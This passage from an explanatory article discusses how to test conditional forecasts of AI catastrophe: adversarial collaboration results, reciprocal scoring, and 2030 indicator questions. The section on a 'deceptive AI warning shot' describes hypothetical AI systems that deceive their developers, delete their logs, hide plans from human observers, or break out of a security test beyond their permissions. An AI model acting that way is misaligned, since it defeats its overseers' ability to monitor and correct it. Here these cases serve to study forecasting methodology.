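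*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* also reports that the answer to one of the best questions resolving by 2030 should narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the two sides by about 1.2 points, on average over its possible answers. During the project itself, the concerned group's median fell by about four times as much, from 25% to 20%. Karger says that several participants attributed their changes to other developments in AI at the time, and that a few people may account for most of the drop.

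One question from the debate project comes close to the running example of war and misalignment. It was whether at least two major powers would officially declare war and fight for at least a year by 2030, and it was among the questions that would most change the concerned group's estimate of AI risk. Karger suggests that the group may expect war to speed up investment in AI. The question tests a forecast of catastrophe given war, but not how war and misalignment interact. Its wording could also make the test misleading. Governments often fight without declaring war, so an alarming conflict might still count as a "no".

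If the new estimates closely match the old conditional ones, that would show that people know what would change their minds, which is useful to anyone choosing what to monitor. The estimates could still be inaccurate. A forecaster who says 0.1% whatever happens would match perfectly, as would one who looks up their old answer and repeats it. The same people also have to answer both times, whereas the institute's surveys on biological risk used two different panels.

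### Testing the method on questions with quick answers

Researchers can test conditional forecasting without waiting for 2030 by using subjects where many conditions are met every week. McCaslin and colleagues mention that the institute also ran a conditional trees experiment on baseball games, but they give no results and leave the comparison with the AI study to future work.

Baseball lets researchers check both branches of a conditional forecast. In a single game, the home team either leads after five innings or doesn't, but both happen many times over a season of more than 2,000 games. If forecasters say that the home team will win 80% of the time when it leads after five innings and 35% of the time when it doesn't, researchers can check both numbers. They could even check an interaction by asking how the chance of winning depends on having the lead, having the best pitcher available,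 and having both.

Events in politics and technology repeat less often. Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023) was a tournament that ran until the end of 2024, with a new conditional question each week and about 60 planned in total. Forecasters predicted both branches of each question, but only the branch whose condition came true could be scored. Sixty scored branches would be enough to learn something about who is good at conditional forecasting. They would show less about whether forecasters get the *difference* between two branches right, because each question covers a different subject and its other branch is never scored. Someone could score well by giving sensible probabilities for the likely branches and ignoring how the events are connected.

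Researchers could test whether a person's beliefs about dependence are informative by comparing their conditional forecast with their unconditional forecast of the same event. If someone gives an event a 14% probability overall but 30% given war, and war comes, the 30% should on average score better than the 14%. If the conditional forecasts don't score better over many questions, the person's beliefs about dependence aren't improving their forecasts. Researchers can run this test without knowing what would have happened if war had not come.

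Forecasters' scores on ordinary questions may not predict their scores on conditional ones, and they didn't for AI forecasters. People may also misunderstand the conditions. McCaslin and colleagues found conditional questions hard to write and answer.

Forecasts of rare events need their own tests. Karger describes one to Rodriguez and Harris that uses causes of death whose frequency is known. Rodriguez first guessed that the chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After Karger told her that the chance of dying from lightning was about one in 300,000, she changed her answer to one in 70,000, close to the figure he gave of about one in 50,000. One success is weak evidence, and Karger says it isn't yet clear whether such comparisons help on average or pull people towards the wrong number. The institute can test this on thousands of people without waiting for a catastrophe.

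The same approach would work for interaction terms. Researchers could ask people who haven't seen the lung cancer data described earlier to estimate the risk with neither asbestos nor smoking, with each alone, and with both. If estimates for the combined exposure were consistently close to the sum of the separate effects, or far above the true figure, researchers would have reason to expect similar errors about war and AI. They could also test whether people are more accurate when they see all four combinations at once.

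All these tests are limited because they ask about subjects with base rates, such as lung cancer and baseball, and AI catastrophes have none. Karger hopes to approach the harder questions in steps, for instance by asking how likely a random person will be to die from lightning 50 years from now, when today's base rate will be less relevant but still of some use.

Long time horizons are a separate difficulty. McCaslin and colleagues note that most studies of forecasting accuracy cover periods of up to two years, and that in one well-known competition the average question was open for 214 days. They also cite work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others, in which experts beat simple extrapolation from base rates over 25 years on some types of question, although they were much less accurate than over the first two years. Forecasts about AI have been wrong even over short periods. A model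 met the virology condition in the biological risk survey years before most respondents expected. Misjudging when a condition will be met doesn't show that the forecast of what follows is wrong, but it is a reason for less confidence in both forecasts.

### Predicting another panel

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes a way to score forecasts on questions that nobody can resolve in time. In reciprocal scoring, organizers randomly assign highly accurate forecasters to separate teams, and each team predicts the median of the other team's answers. The organizers can calculate the scores the next day, even for a question about 2100.

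This suits conditional questions particularly well because organizers don't have to annul any forecasts. They could score the forecasts for both war and no war, or for all sixteen combinations in a conditional tree, and forecasters would earn as much for an unlikely combination as for a likely one.

The idea is that if you can't see the other team's answers but know its members are careful and well informed, your best guess about their answers is often your best guess about the truth. But other strategies could also score well. The teams could agree on a number in advance, or everyone could save effort by choosing an obvious figure and expecting others to do the same. Karger and colleagues say that organizers need ground rules that make these strategies impractical or unattractive, so that honest effort is the only stable outcome.

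An experiment gives some support for rewarding forecasters for predicting what other forecasters would say. Karger tells Rodriguez and Harris about a study in which 1,500 members of the public answered questions that would resolve soon. About 500 received no reward for accuracy, 500 were paid according to how close they came to the truth, and 500 were paid for predicting what a group of superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the group without incentives.

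The superforecasters in that experiment already had an excellent record on similar questions. The experiment showed that people do well when they try to match a group known to be accurate, but no group has such a record on human extinction. Karger makes a related point about choosing whom to predict, which is that if people had to predict the answer of a random person in New York on a complicated subject, their best answer might be 50%.

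The method can also hide what people know. Suppose every member of both teams privately shares the first forecaster's view that the risk of catastrophe is 10% with both war and misalignment, but each assumes that the others will add up the separate effects. They will all write 6% and get perfect scores, but their forecasts won't show the 4-point interaction they all believe in. Someone with unusual knowledge faces the same pressure, since an answer that is right but unpopular loses money.

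Karger and colleagues call their measures a silver standard and advise treating them with caution. They would trust the scores only where there is evidence that they reduce noise or bias, or help predict outcomes that researchers can check. To test this, they suggest pairing every long-range question about events with a question about the other team's forecast of those events. In the 2022 tournament, the institute asked people for their own estimates of existential risk without rewarding accuracy, then asked them to predict the superforecasters' and experts' answers. Its report relies mainly on the first set. Asking for both seems sensible for interactions too, because a large difference between what people believe and what they expect others to say would suggest that reciprocal scoring was suppressing information.

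### What would settle the 2030 indicators

The probability that an indicator event will happen by 2030 is an ordinary forecast, so researchers can score it whether or not the event happens. The table gives the average answers from July 2023 for four of the indicators in the conditional trees study.

| Event by 2030 | Superforecasters' probability | Their update factor | Experts' probability | Their update factor |
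|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive AI warning shot | 32% | 3.2 | 66% | 1.1 |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years | 33% | 2.5 | 17% | 1.2 |
| Administrative disempowerment | 16% | 13.4 | 37% | 1.9 |
| AI systems buy goods autonomously | 35% | 1.0 | 54% | 1.6 |

A deceptive warning shot would give the experts' average forecast a Brier score of 0.12 and the superforecasters' 0.46. Without one, the scores would be 0.44 and 0.10. The full criteria that McCaslin and colleagues published allow a "yes" in any of three ways:

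- A system from one of the top three AI labs does something its designers did not intend. The company, a government or an independent regulator investigates, and reports that the system deceived its developers or deployers, or may have done so.
- A system from one of these labs does something unintended that causes at least $10,000 of damage, and a panel of experts concludes that it was hiding its plan from human observers or deceiving them about it.
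- A top lab publicly reports that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively, or did something equivalent.

The first criterion is met only if investigators report that an AI agent deceived the people who built or deployed it, for example by deleting its logs. Passive concealment counts, and so does a finding that the agent "may have acted" deceptively. If an agent broke out of a security test and into another company's computers, an official finding that it exceeded its permissions would not be enough, nor would a finding that it tricked the other company's security software, if that were the only deception.

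A lab could meet the third criterion much more easily, without any accident or damage, by testing a model for deception and publishing what it found. Yet McCaslin and colleagues' one-line summary of the question begins "After a costly incident". A superforecaster who imagined such an incident might have expected to become three times as worried, but then react little to a lab result that technically meets the condition. A second survey would then seem to refute the forecast, even though the problem was the question's wording.

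It's also unclear who would decide whether a deceptive warning shot had occurred. McCaslin and colleagues did not include it among the indicators they put on forecasting platforms. Unless the researchers or someone they appoint rules on it, readers could reach different conclusions from the same incident report.

The revenue question is more precise, but it can't resolve as "yes" early. Revenue from deep learning must at least double over *each* two-year period between 2023 and 2030, according to at least one of four named market research firms. Doubling every two years means growth of about 41% a year, or elevenfold over the seven years. AI companies' own sales figures don't count. Early growth can't make up for a later slowdown, so a "no" wouldn't necessarily mean that the AI industry had stayed small. If revenue grew tenfold by 2026 and then only by half in the next two years, the answer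 would be "no", even though revenue would be far higher than if it had doubled every two years.

An early 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* shows a community forecast of 7.9% from 16 people, about half the superforecasters' average. The event may be less dramatic than its name. One criterion concerns cutting 1% of a population off from their money. For comparison, the question page gives the example of British banks, which froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 over possible financial crime. That is more than 1% of the British population if each account belonged to a different person. An overzealous fraud detection system could therefore come close to the threshold if the freezes lasted long enough, without any AI system seeking power.

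The question about autonomous purchasing may offer the best test of predicted updates, although the superforecasters considered it a poor warning sign. It could easily resolve "yes", for example if a senior executive of a company with $500 million in annual revenue stated that AI systems handle at least 40% of its purchasing on their own, or if AI products that make complex, novel purchasing decisions reached a million users. Neither event would shock the world, so other changes in opinion are less likely to obscure the result than after a disaster. The groups also made different predictions, with the experts' average factor of 1.6 taking their estimate of extinction from about 17% to 27% and the superforecasters expecting no change. Only four experts rated this question, so the researchers would need to put it to a larger group before the event happens.
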